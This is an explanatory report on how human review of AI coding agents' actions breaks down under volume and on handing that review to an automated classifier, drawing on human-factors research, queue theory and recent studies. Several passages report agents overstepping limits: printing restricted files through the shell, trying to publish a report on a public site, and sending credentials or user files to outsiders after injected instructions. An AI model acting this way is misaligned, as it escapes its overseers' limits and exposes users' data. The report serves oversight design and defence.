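# Handing the review of AI actions to automation when human reviewers are overloaded

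## Reviewing an agent's actions and the idea of adaptive automation

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent with the right access can do damage, for example by wiping a database or publishing a private file, so the companies that build agents usually have a person review its actions. This reviewer can approve, refuse or reverse what the agent does. Often the agent pauses before an action and asks for permission, which is called an approval request or, in most products, a permission prompt.

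Agents can propose actions faster than people can read them, and companies have begun to hand off part of the checking to other software. After such a handoff, an automated reviewer, usually a second AI model with fixed rules, allows or blocks actions in the person's place. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who clicked "approve" often enough stopped paying close attention. In August 2026, the company announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automated reviewer would do the checking in new sessions on its individual and team plans unless the user chose otherwise.

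In the 1970s, researchers working on aircraft cockpits began to study when a machine should take over from a person and when it should hand control back. They called this adaptive automation. Their work concerns pilots and plant operators, and it is uncertain how well nearly every part of it applies to people who review AI agents.

### One task and three places to check it

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests, which are small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Reading and searching are mostly harmless, but the edit and the two test runs could do harm, because running a test executes code.

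A person can check this work before an action happens. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. For the failing tests, that would mean roughly three approval requests, or fewer if the user had already allowed the test command. In plan mode, the agent first writes down what it intends to do, and the user can edit or approve the whole plan before any file changes. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* presents this option as a remedy for repeated prompts that users tune out.

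The second place is during the run, when the steps appear on the screen as they happen and pressing Esc cancels whatever the agent is doing. This only works if somebody is watching. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's own usage data, new users interrupt about 5 percent of work steps and experienced users around 9 percent. The share of sessions without manual approval also rises with experience, from around 20 percent to over 40 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, with experienced users no longer approving each step but stepping in when something goes wrong.

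After the agent acts, the reviewer can read the changes line by line and undo them. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to reverse. These copies can't restore a remote database or take back a deployment, so a reviewer who checks those actions afterwards can discover harm but not prevent it. A late check is therefore more useful when the action is reversible, and for a local test repair it may be nearly as useful as an early one.

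Oversight is somewhat messier in practice. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the authors' own company, Microsoft. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning together with it, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent has done anything, a stage that earlier research had largely overlooked. Developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Passing tests are weak evidence of correctness in the example above, where the agent's whole task is to make the tests pass.

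### Misses and false alarms

Any reviewer, human or automated, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks or escalates. Escalating an action means sending it to a person instead of letting software decide.

Anthropic's August announcement includes counts for the first of these. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic had its automated reviewer assess the same commands.

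| Reviewer | Dangerous commands | Blocked | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 | 143 | 910 | 86.4% |
| Automated reviewer | 1,053 | 937 | 116 | 11.0% |

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people guarding a real system may well do better, but the gap is still very large.

A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who blocks everything never misses a dangerous action. Anthropic published no false alarm count from this study, so the numbers in this example are invented. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, a reviewer with a 10 percent miss rate and a 2 percent false alarm rate would stop 9 dangerous actions and about 200 harmless ones. Because dangerous actions are rare, about 96 percent of the stops would be mistakes, even though both rates look respectable.

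Claude Code users approve 97 percent of approval requests. If nearly all requests are harmless, the false alarm rate for people in ordinary use cannot be much above 3 percent. Approving almost everything by habit produces both a very low false alarm rate and a very high miss rate.

### What adaptive automation was meant to cure

In early practice, engineers divided work between people and machines once, at the design stage. A well-known aid was a list, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgment) and what machines do better (repetition, fast response). *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) traces the break with this practice to a 1974 University of Illinois project, sponsored by the US Air Force, that applied artificial intelligence to cockpits. The investigators, including William Rouse, kept finding situations in which the pilot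 and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting actions. The Fitts list did not help, because often either party could do the job acceptably, and Rouse came to ask why a task should belong permanently to one of them. *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer* (Rouse, 1976) is an early published version of the idea. Rouse later recalled that pilots who heard about it in those years responded with anything from thoughtful caution to ridicule.

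The fullest early case for adaptive automation came out of a US Navy programme. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe two opposite problems. At certain moments a fighter pilot has more to do than anyone could manage unaided. But permanent automation turns the pilot into a passive monitor, a role that people fill badly. Pilots become bored and complacent, lose track of what the system is doing, and lose manual skill. The researchers proposed adjusting the division of labour to demand. The pilot would fly by hand at moderate load and pass functions to the machine at the peaks, to keep mental workload from becoming too high or too low.

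Fixed automation did not reliably reduce workload. Parasuraman and colleagues quote McDaniel's 1988 argument that a pilot must continuously watch any critical function whose automation is not perfectly reliable. A pilot who is watching can intervene in about one second, but one who is busy with something else needs several seconds because he must first notice the fault and work out what has failed, and the aircraft may not survive that long. The automation therefore frees none of his attention for other work.

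In 1992 all of this was more a research programme than a finding. Its authors described four kinds of trigger that could start a switch: critical events, measured workload, physiological signals and models of the pilot's performance. They had little evidence that any of these worked, and called their own design advice mostly "armchair" analysis. Experiments followed, and two decades later Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), several of them pioneers of the field, concluded in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* that adaptive automation had at least partly reduced the problems of unbalanced workload, complacency and lost awareness, with the choice of trigger still unresolved.

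### Adaptive and adaptable

In 1996 Mark Scerbo defined adaptive automation broadly, as systems in which the level of automation or the number of automated systems can change in real time. In 2001 he distinguished adaptive automation, where either the person or the system can make the change, from adaptable automation, where only the person can. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used this distinction as the basis for experiments in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*.

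A shift of control between human and machine is not enough to make automation adaptive. Inagaki describes pilots who have prepared an automatic landing when air traffic control sends them to a different runway that lacks the equipment for it. They switch off the autopilot and fly the approach by hand. Control shifts to the pilots at a stressful moment, and the shift is not based on any criterion about their workload or performance.

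Claude Code has examples of both kinds. A user who presses Shift+Tab to move from automated review to Manual mode is using adaptable automation. The product also has an adaptive element, because it falls back to manual approvals by itself if the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can make no progress. That trigger counts blocks and does not measure how busy or tired the human reviewer is. Apart from these switches, the default is static automation, which Rouse and Parasuraman wanted to replace. Software takes over the checking when the session opens and keeps it regardless of the person's workload.

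### Levels of automation, and a ladder for review

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the standard scale of automation in 1978. Its ten levels range from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it acts without any human involvement.

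Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that a system can automate each of four functions to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In a review, software can collect the files that a command would touch and work out the command's likely effect, and still leave the decision to a person.

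An agent that asks before every action is already at level 5 on the 1978 scale, so the scale does little to distinguish who checks the actions. A separate, shorter scale for checking might have the following levels.

| Rung | What happens to a proposed action | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It waits for a person | Approves or refuses every action |
| 2 | Software analyses it and recommends an answer | Decides every action, with advice |
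| 3 | Fixed rules allow certain kinds; the rest wait | Decides the rest |
| 4 | An automated reviewer allows, blocks or escalates it | Decides the escalated actions |
| 5 | An automated reviewer allows or blocks it | Sees a log |

Manual mode in Claude Code is close to rung 1. A mode that accepts file edits inside the working folder but still asks about most other commands is on rung 3. The automated reviewer is on rung 4, since users can write rules that require a person to review certain requests. The important step is from rung 3, where a person has judged a whole class of actions in advance, to rung 4, where software judges the case at hand. Claude Code also has a mode that bypasses permissions, which is not on the ladder because it removes nearly all the checking instead of moving it to another party.

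An agent's ability does not determine which rung to use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can hold even a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy. They rank the levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Their definition of a user includes other AI systems, so in their scheme the approver may be a machine.

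### Supervising a supervisor

In the cockpit, automation takes over a task the pilot was doing. Pilots usually handle navigation themselves at takeoff, often hand both horizontal and vertical navigation to the automation in cruise, and may take one back for the descent, flying that part themselves.

An agent does the task from the start, and the human reviewer supervises it. The handoff automates only the checking, so the reviewer then supervises a second machine that checks the agent. If the reviewer takes control back, they return to reading approval requests while the agent continues to write the code.

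This makes McDaniel's problem worse. To check whether the automated reviewer was right to allow a command, a person has to read the command and work out its effects, which is the work the handoff was supposed to save. Doing this for every decision would cancel the gain, so the person probably has to rely on samples, logs and the actions that the software blocked. The blocked actions also give a lopsided picture, because people notice when a wrong block holds up the agent but can't distinguish a wrong approval from any other until the damage appears.

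The early experiments on passive monitoring also differ in how well they apply to reviewing an agent's actions. In 1981 Wickens and Kessel asked people to detect a sudden change in how a tracking task responded to control. People who were steering noticed it faster than people who only watched, apparently because they could feel the change through their hands. A reviewer never had that kind of contact with the agent's work. A 1987 experiment by Fuld, Liu and Wickens is closer to a review queue. People either assigned customers to one of three waiting lines and caught their own errors, or watched for errors in assignments they believed a computer had made. They did better when watching. The result is shaky, because the "computer" was replaying each person's own earlier choices and they may have recognised the hard cases. Still, it suggests that the disadvantage of only watching may be limited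 to tasks like steering, a possibility Parasuraman and colleagues raised themselves.

Anthropic's study gives more direct evidence of what a person might add behind an automated reviewer. Human testers had blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through. They were answering ordinary approval requests, not looking for the software's mistakes, so a reviewer assigned to look for those mistakes might catch more.

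## How human review runs out of capacity

Review capacity is the number of actions per hour that reviewers can check at a stated level of accuracy. The definition includes accuracy because reviewers can always clear more actions by checking each one less carefully. When agents propose more actions than reviewers can check, either a backlog builds up and agents wait, or reviewers keep pace by checking badly. Bad checking can go unnoticed for months because, unlike a backlog, it keeps the queue empty and leaves no one's agent stuck.

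*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the failure that occurs when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. Reviewers may come to trust the output too much and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests can also lead them to approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can set in long before any particular failure gets through.

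Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes between the oversight a process needs, the capacity to provide it, and the oversight that actually happens. An organisation may have enough qualified people and still skip the checks because they cost money or because nobody insists on them.

### The queue condition

Reviewers can keep up only if this holds:

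requests per hour ≤ number of reviewers × reviews per hour by each reviewer

Suppose 40 agents each make 30 approval requests an hour, and one reviewer needs 30 seconds for each request. The agents produce 1,200 requests an hour and the reviewer can answer at most 120, so the backlog grows by at least 1,080 an hour. After an eight-hour day it stands at 8,640 requests or more, which is at least 72 hours of work for that reviewer.

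Ten reviewers could keep up if they worked without pause, but people take breaks. At 70 percent utilisation, meaning that reviewers spend 70 percent of their working time on reviews, one reviewer answers 84 requests an hour, or 7 percent of the total, and checking everything would take 15 reviewers. The numbers are invented, but one reviewer still couldn't keep up if they changed moderately. Halving the review time to 15 seconds, for example, raises the share from 7 to 14 percent.

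This arithmetic assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. That is true of an agent that submits a finished code change and starts on the next task. An agent that stops at every approval request can't send another until somebody answers. If every agent in the example worked this way, the backlog could never exceed 40, but the agents would be idle most of the time. Each would get an answer about every 20 minutes, work for two minutes and wait for the other 18, so the 40 agents would do the work of four. Faster answers would reduce the waiting, which gives the reviewer a strong incentive to approve quickly.

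Even reviewers with some spare capacity will have a queue, because requests arrive in bunches. Under textbook assumptions (one reviewer, random arrivals, review times that vary a lot), the average wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 30-second reviews, the average wait is 70 seconds when the reviewer is busy 70 percent of the time, four and a half minutes at 90 percent and nine and a half minutes at 95 percent. A team that plans its staffing to keep reviewers busy all the time should therefore expect long delays.

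The figure of 70 percent comes from research on people rather than from queueing theory. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several earlier studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a later experiment with 74 participants, in which simulated vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier. This supports a general decline with load, and 70 percent is probably best treated as a rule of thumb. Those operators were directing vehicles, and the level at which someone reading shell commands begins to miss things could be higher or lower.

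### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of robots that one person can control effectively, which they call fan-out. In the form that Cummings and Mitchell give, it is:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up. While one robot runs unattended, the person can attend to NT/IT others.

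Each agent in the example works for two minutes between requests and needs 30 seconds of the reviewer's time, so fan-out is 2/0.5 + 1, or 5. The queue condition gives a limit of 4 agents per reviewer. The formulas differ because fan-out accounts for the agent stopping while it is reviewed, which reduces its requests from 30 an hour to 24.

Cummings and Mitchell regarded this as an ideal upper limit, because it ignores waiting. A vehicle that needs help may have to wait while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed the problem, which they describe as a loss of situation awareness, meaning the person's grasp of what is going on. They added both kinds of wait time (WT) to the denominator:

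fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each request in the example waits another 30 seconds on average before the reviewer turns to it, fan-out drops from 5 to 3.

One simulation tested how much waiting matters by having one person supervise four unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft followed preplanned routes, and the operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because of unnoticed problems. In a highly automated "management by exception" setting, the automation went ahead unless the operator objected. Even with this setting, which should shorten the queue, unnoticed problems alone lowered the predicted capacity by 36 percent.

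That last result is a warning for anyone who hands checking to software and expects a person to step in when needed, but it applies only partly to the review of AI actions. An approval request appears on the screen, so a reviewer is less likely to overlook it than an operator is to overlook a drifting aircraft. An agent that goes wrong without asking for approval gives no such signal, which makes it more like the simulated aircraft.

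Fan-out is also a flawed measure for approvals because it counts an interaction as successful if the robot gets going again, and an approval always gets the agent going again. A reviewer who spends one second on each request has a fan-out of 121, and a reviewer who approves requests without reading them would score highest.

### What the approval rate can't tell

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests, most of them harmless, that they start approving out of habit. The usual evidence is that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users are clicking by reflex, and points out that users reject 39 percent of plans when the agent presents a whole plan.

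The approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether reviewers are reading the requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who blocked only dangerous actions would approve 99.9 percent. Users who reject 3 percent may also be rejecting some requests that aren't dangerous, for example because the agent misunderstood the task. The approval rate for plans is a poor comparison, because people can reject a plan as a matter of taste. To find out whether reviewers are reading, someone has to insert a request that a careful reviewer would refuse.

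### The test with planted commands

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers did this. A research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. The testers were paid professionals who knew they were being evaluated. The swap changed only the text of the request, so approving the dangerous command caused no harm.

The automated reviewer is a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It blocked 89 percent of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed.

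| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have missed 110, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. Having a person answer every request would have lowered the miss rate only slightly, from 11.0 to 10.4 percent.

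The human reviewer adds less than the separate miss rates suggest. If people's errors had been unrelated to the software's, the testers would also have blocked 13.6 percent of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16 commands, but they blocked only 6. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, which limits how much a second check of the same kind can add.

These numbers call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. Being the vendor helps with recording the answers, but it doesn't settle how the commands were chosen, and the announcement doesn't list them. Claude Code's classifier targets irreversible and destructive actions, so a set of clearly dangerous commands probably suits it. This matters more for the 89 percent than for the 13.6 percent, since people missed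 most of the commands even though the danger was supposed to be plain.

The setting was also artificial, a common weakness in this field. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that empirical work on human oversight consists largely of controlled studies with artificial verification tasks. Testers had none of their own code at risk, so they might have read a command to delete files, reasonably judged it harmless in a disposable environment, and approved it. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual. The lack of risk probably had the larger effect, but the study can't show this.

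Anthropic also has some supporting evidence from real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviewer.

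Each tester saw only one planted command. With 1,053 answers, ordinary sampling error would put the average between about 12 and 16 percent. But it is impossible to tell from one answer per person whether a seventh of the testers were always careful or all of them were careful a seventh of the time. The difference matters to an employer, who could hire or promote consistently careful people into the reviewing job, but would need to change the job itself if everyone is careful only some of the time.

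### Does performance fall because people get tired?

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may well be part of the reason for the testers' decline.

Anthropic did not publish how many testers were in each group. If 100 testers saw the planted command after 50 requests, the 5 percent who blocked it were 5 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent. If only 20 testers saw it at that point, the 5 percent was one person.

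The two groups may also have contained different people. The announcement doesn't say whether the planted command was timed at random. Someone who clicks through requests quickly reaches the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads them, so the late group could have had more fast clickers from the start. The rate would then fall across the study even if no individual got worse.

A third possibility is that testers learned what to expect. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous requests are. After n harmless requests in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of probability, puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 7 after 5 requests and 1 in 52 after 50. Even a fully rested tester who reasoned this way would pay less attention later in the session.

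The explanations call for different remedies. Breaks and shorter shifts should help tired reviewers but would do little for those who have correctly learned that nearly every request is harmless.

### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a particular object in a cluttered picture, as airport screeners do with bags. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the object was present. People missed about 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this increase the low-prevalence effect.

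Part of the explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. In follow-up work, Wolfe's group found that false alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests that people's willingness to report a target had changed more than their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

Demanding stronger evidence is in one sense correct. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence would be if the request were dangerous than if it were harmless. A reviewer who wants to minimise expected cost should block a request when:

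likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a needless block are equally harmful and half of the requests are dangerous, the threshold is 1, so any evidence that leans towards danger is enough to justify blocking. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the threshold rises to 999. It falls back to about 1 if a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a needless block, which is probably true when the choice is between deleting a production database and a short delay. In a test environment, a miss does the tester no harm, so by this formula it is sensible to approve almost everything.

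Some misses have a simpler cause. In a 2007 study, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff asked whether people in these experiments were answering too fast to stop themselves, and many of the extra misses disappeared once participants could correct their last answer. A reviewer who has pressed the same key fifty times may press it again before taking in the text. The reviewer may then have no chance to correct the mistake, because an approved command may run at once.

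Reading a command differs from searching a picture because the whole command is usually on the screen, so the reviewer doesn't literally have to find anything. The closest equivalent to ending a search early is to stop after the first few words of a long command and miss a harmful part in the middle. Anthropic did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared, so we can't tell from its study how much of the 86 percent miss rate is due to rarity. But dangerous requests are probably rarer in ordinary use than in the study, which by itself would push the miss rate up.

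A team can measure its own reviewers much as Anthropic measured the testers. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known-bad items into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. For real past cases, where the right answer may be in doubt, they suggest first judging each case with ample time, then comparing those judgments with what reviewers catch under a normal load. The difference shows how much the load contributes to missed cases. Planted items make bad requests less rare for reviewers, so they may improve the performance they measure.

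### What happened when volume tripled at one company

The best field evidence on both kinds of failure concerns pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that someone normally checks before it joins the shared code. It is a much larger unit than an approval request because it bundles many agent actions, and the reviewer sees it after the work is finished.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it ten months later. By then the company was labeling about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

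| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so almost all of the extra human reviewing was of the lightest kind.

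The share of pull requests that received human comments fell from 39 to 21 percent, but because total volume tripled, people at the company commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before. That increase was roughly proportional to the growth in the number of reviewers. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed capacity for review with comments, and the rest of the additional pull requests received no human comments. By the same calculation, the number of pull requests with no human review at all rose about ninefold.

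First, the queue grew. The 90th percentile time from first commit to completion of a pull request rose through 2025 to a peak of nearly 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received human comments, the equivalent figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company shortened its overall queue by letting more work bypass human reviewers, some of it through automatic approval.

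*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) predicts roughly this outcome. It argues that review becomes nominal when volume persistently exceeds capacity, provided that capacity grows slowly, submitters can add work with little effort, and accountability for detected errors falls on the reviewers or on the organisation that deploys the AI. The company fits this description in part, but not all of its human review became nominal, since the reviews with comments continued.

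It is also unclear how much harm the thinner review did. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The automated reviews may have caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the earlier human reviews may never have caught much. An approval without comment doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who doesn't read it.

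This was one company, which pushed AI use strongly and set no limits on spending for AI tools. Results from open-source projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations on GitHub. The share of pull requests with a formal human review stayed at around 80 percent for those without traceable AI use, and was typically about 8 points lower for those with it. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a small number of prolific people. The rate for "fleet operators", a group at the most automated end, fell below 30 percent, but they were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use, when their rate was about 50 percent.

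*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of about 33,600 pull requests that agents had written in popular repositories. People may have read some of these without leaving a record. Where there was discussion, agents wrote 72 percent of the comments.

### Volume at Anthropic

The volume at an AI company can far exceed what these studies cover. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure appears to be a peak. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on the 9th. Even at 17,000 a day, the volume had grown nearly sevenfold in just over three months.

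Spending ten minutes on each of 17,000 changes a day would take about 2,800 hours of review daily. That would require roughly 500 full-time reviewers, each spending 70 percent of an eight-hour day on reviews. Hiring can't keep up with a workload that grows sevenfold in a few months.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that reviews had to scale with the pace of development or become a bottleneck. Clinton describes Claude as both the primary author and the primary reviewer of the company's code. The reasoning is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If human review takes a fifth of the time needed to produce a change, even instant coding makes the process at most five times faster.

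According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team that builds Claude Code explicitly aims for the smallest amount of human review time that does not raise the number of reverts or incidents. The team thus treats human attention as the scarce resource, which the queue condition suggests it is. This approach depends on errors coming to light quickly, because a harmful change that causes trouble a year later would not appear in either count while the team was deciding how much review it could drop.

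## Reducing approvals without automating the judgement

The queue condition also holds if fewer requests reach people, so reviewers who can't keep up don't necessarily need software to judge actions for them. Several measures reduce the number of requests while a person still makes every decision, either case by case or by setting limits in advance. These measures stay on rungs 1 to 3 of the ladder of review. The invented example of 40 agents helps compare them. The agents make 1,200 requests an hour and one reviewer answers 84, so checking everything takes 15 reviewers.

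Approval requests can be unclear as well as too numerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had a flaw that could lead to this. It counts human review among the causes in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The collection can't show how often approval fails, since people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong. But cutting the number of requests would do little for those 31 cases unless the remaining requests also became clearer.

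### Slowing agents down

A team can let its agents wait for review. Agents that stop at every request already do this. For agents that keep working while requests are pending, the team can cap the number of open requests and pause the agents when they reach it. Either way, the backlog stays small at any level of staffing, so overload never strictly forces a team to hand review to automation. However, with one reviewer, the 40 agents in this example do the work of about four, so about 90 percent of the work doesn't get done.

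A developer with one agent loses much less by waiting for approvals. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use the automated reviewer ship about 25 percent more pull requests. They chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway, so the figure may overstate how much waiting for approvals reduces output.

Waiting does not improve the quality of each check, because a reviewer with a short queue still sees almost nothing but harmless requests. It also only partly protects against an attacker who floods the reviewer with requests in the hope that one gets through. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), rate limits on requests made such attacks less successful, but many still worked.

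### Refusing by default

A request that nobody answers in time can expire as a refusal. This stops the queue from growing, but if the agents carry on, one reviewer in the example answers 84 requests an hour and the other 1,116 expire, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

Strict refusals can even increase the number of requests users have to handle. Zhong and colleagues ran several coding agents on 112 simple file tasks. Google's Gemini CLI, which by default blocks its file tools from accessing anything outside the project folder, completed 75 percent of the tasks and needed 2.2 user interactions per task. Claude Code completed 98 percent and needed 0.9 interactions per task. The two products ran different models, so the policy may not explain the whole gap, but blocked access caused most of Gemini's failures.

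*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents also look for another way when someone refuses them. In 77 of the 290 reports, the restrictions on an agent's file tools didn't cover shell commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file with those tools could print it from the shell. Anthropic describes a case of its own in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated reviewer stopped it.

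Default refusal therefore seems best suited to a short list of things an agent should never do, and it should depend on an action's effect, whatever command produces it. For example, Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

### Confining the agent

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code, where commands can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The agent asks a person before going beyond those limits. Both limits are necessary because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the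 network.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. In the example, that would leave 192 requests an hour, which three reviewers could handle instead of 15. But *Approve What, Exactly?* observes that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and the sandbox removes only harmless ones, the dangerous share rises only to about one in 160, which is probably still rare enough for people to approve out of habit.

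Unlike any kind of approval, a sandbox works even when the user sees no reason to object. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that, because the instruction came from the user, only limits on file and network access would have stopped the agent.

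Somebody has to configure those limits and update them whenever the agent needs something new. Limits that are too tight block ordinary builds and test runs, and many products then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues, who found a badly fitting sandbox in 41 reports, note that repeated offers like these push users to switch the sandbox off.

If the limits are too loose, the agent can still do harm inside them. It can delete anything in a writable project folder, and any permitted connection could be used to send data out. In one case that outsiders reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file made the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the product needs a connection to Anthropic's servers. The company has since closed that route. Isolation also caused a problem for some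 business customers, whose own security software could no longer monitor the agent.

### Undoing actions and reviewing the result

If an action can be undone, a person can review its result instead of approving it beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, on this principle. It holds all of the agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the real files untouched until the user has reviewed and accepted the net changes. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed, so the agent can go back a step if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it lets the agent access sensitive paths, and refuses access if the user doesn't answer in time.

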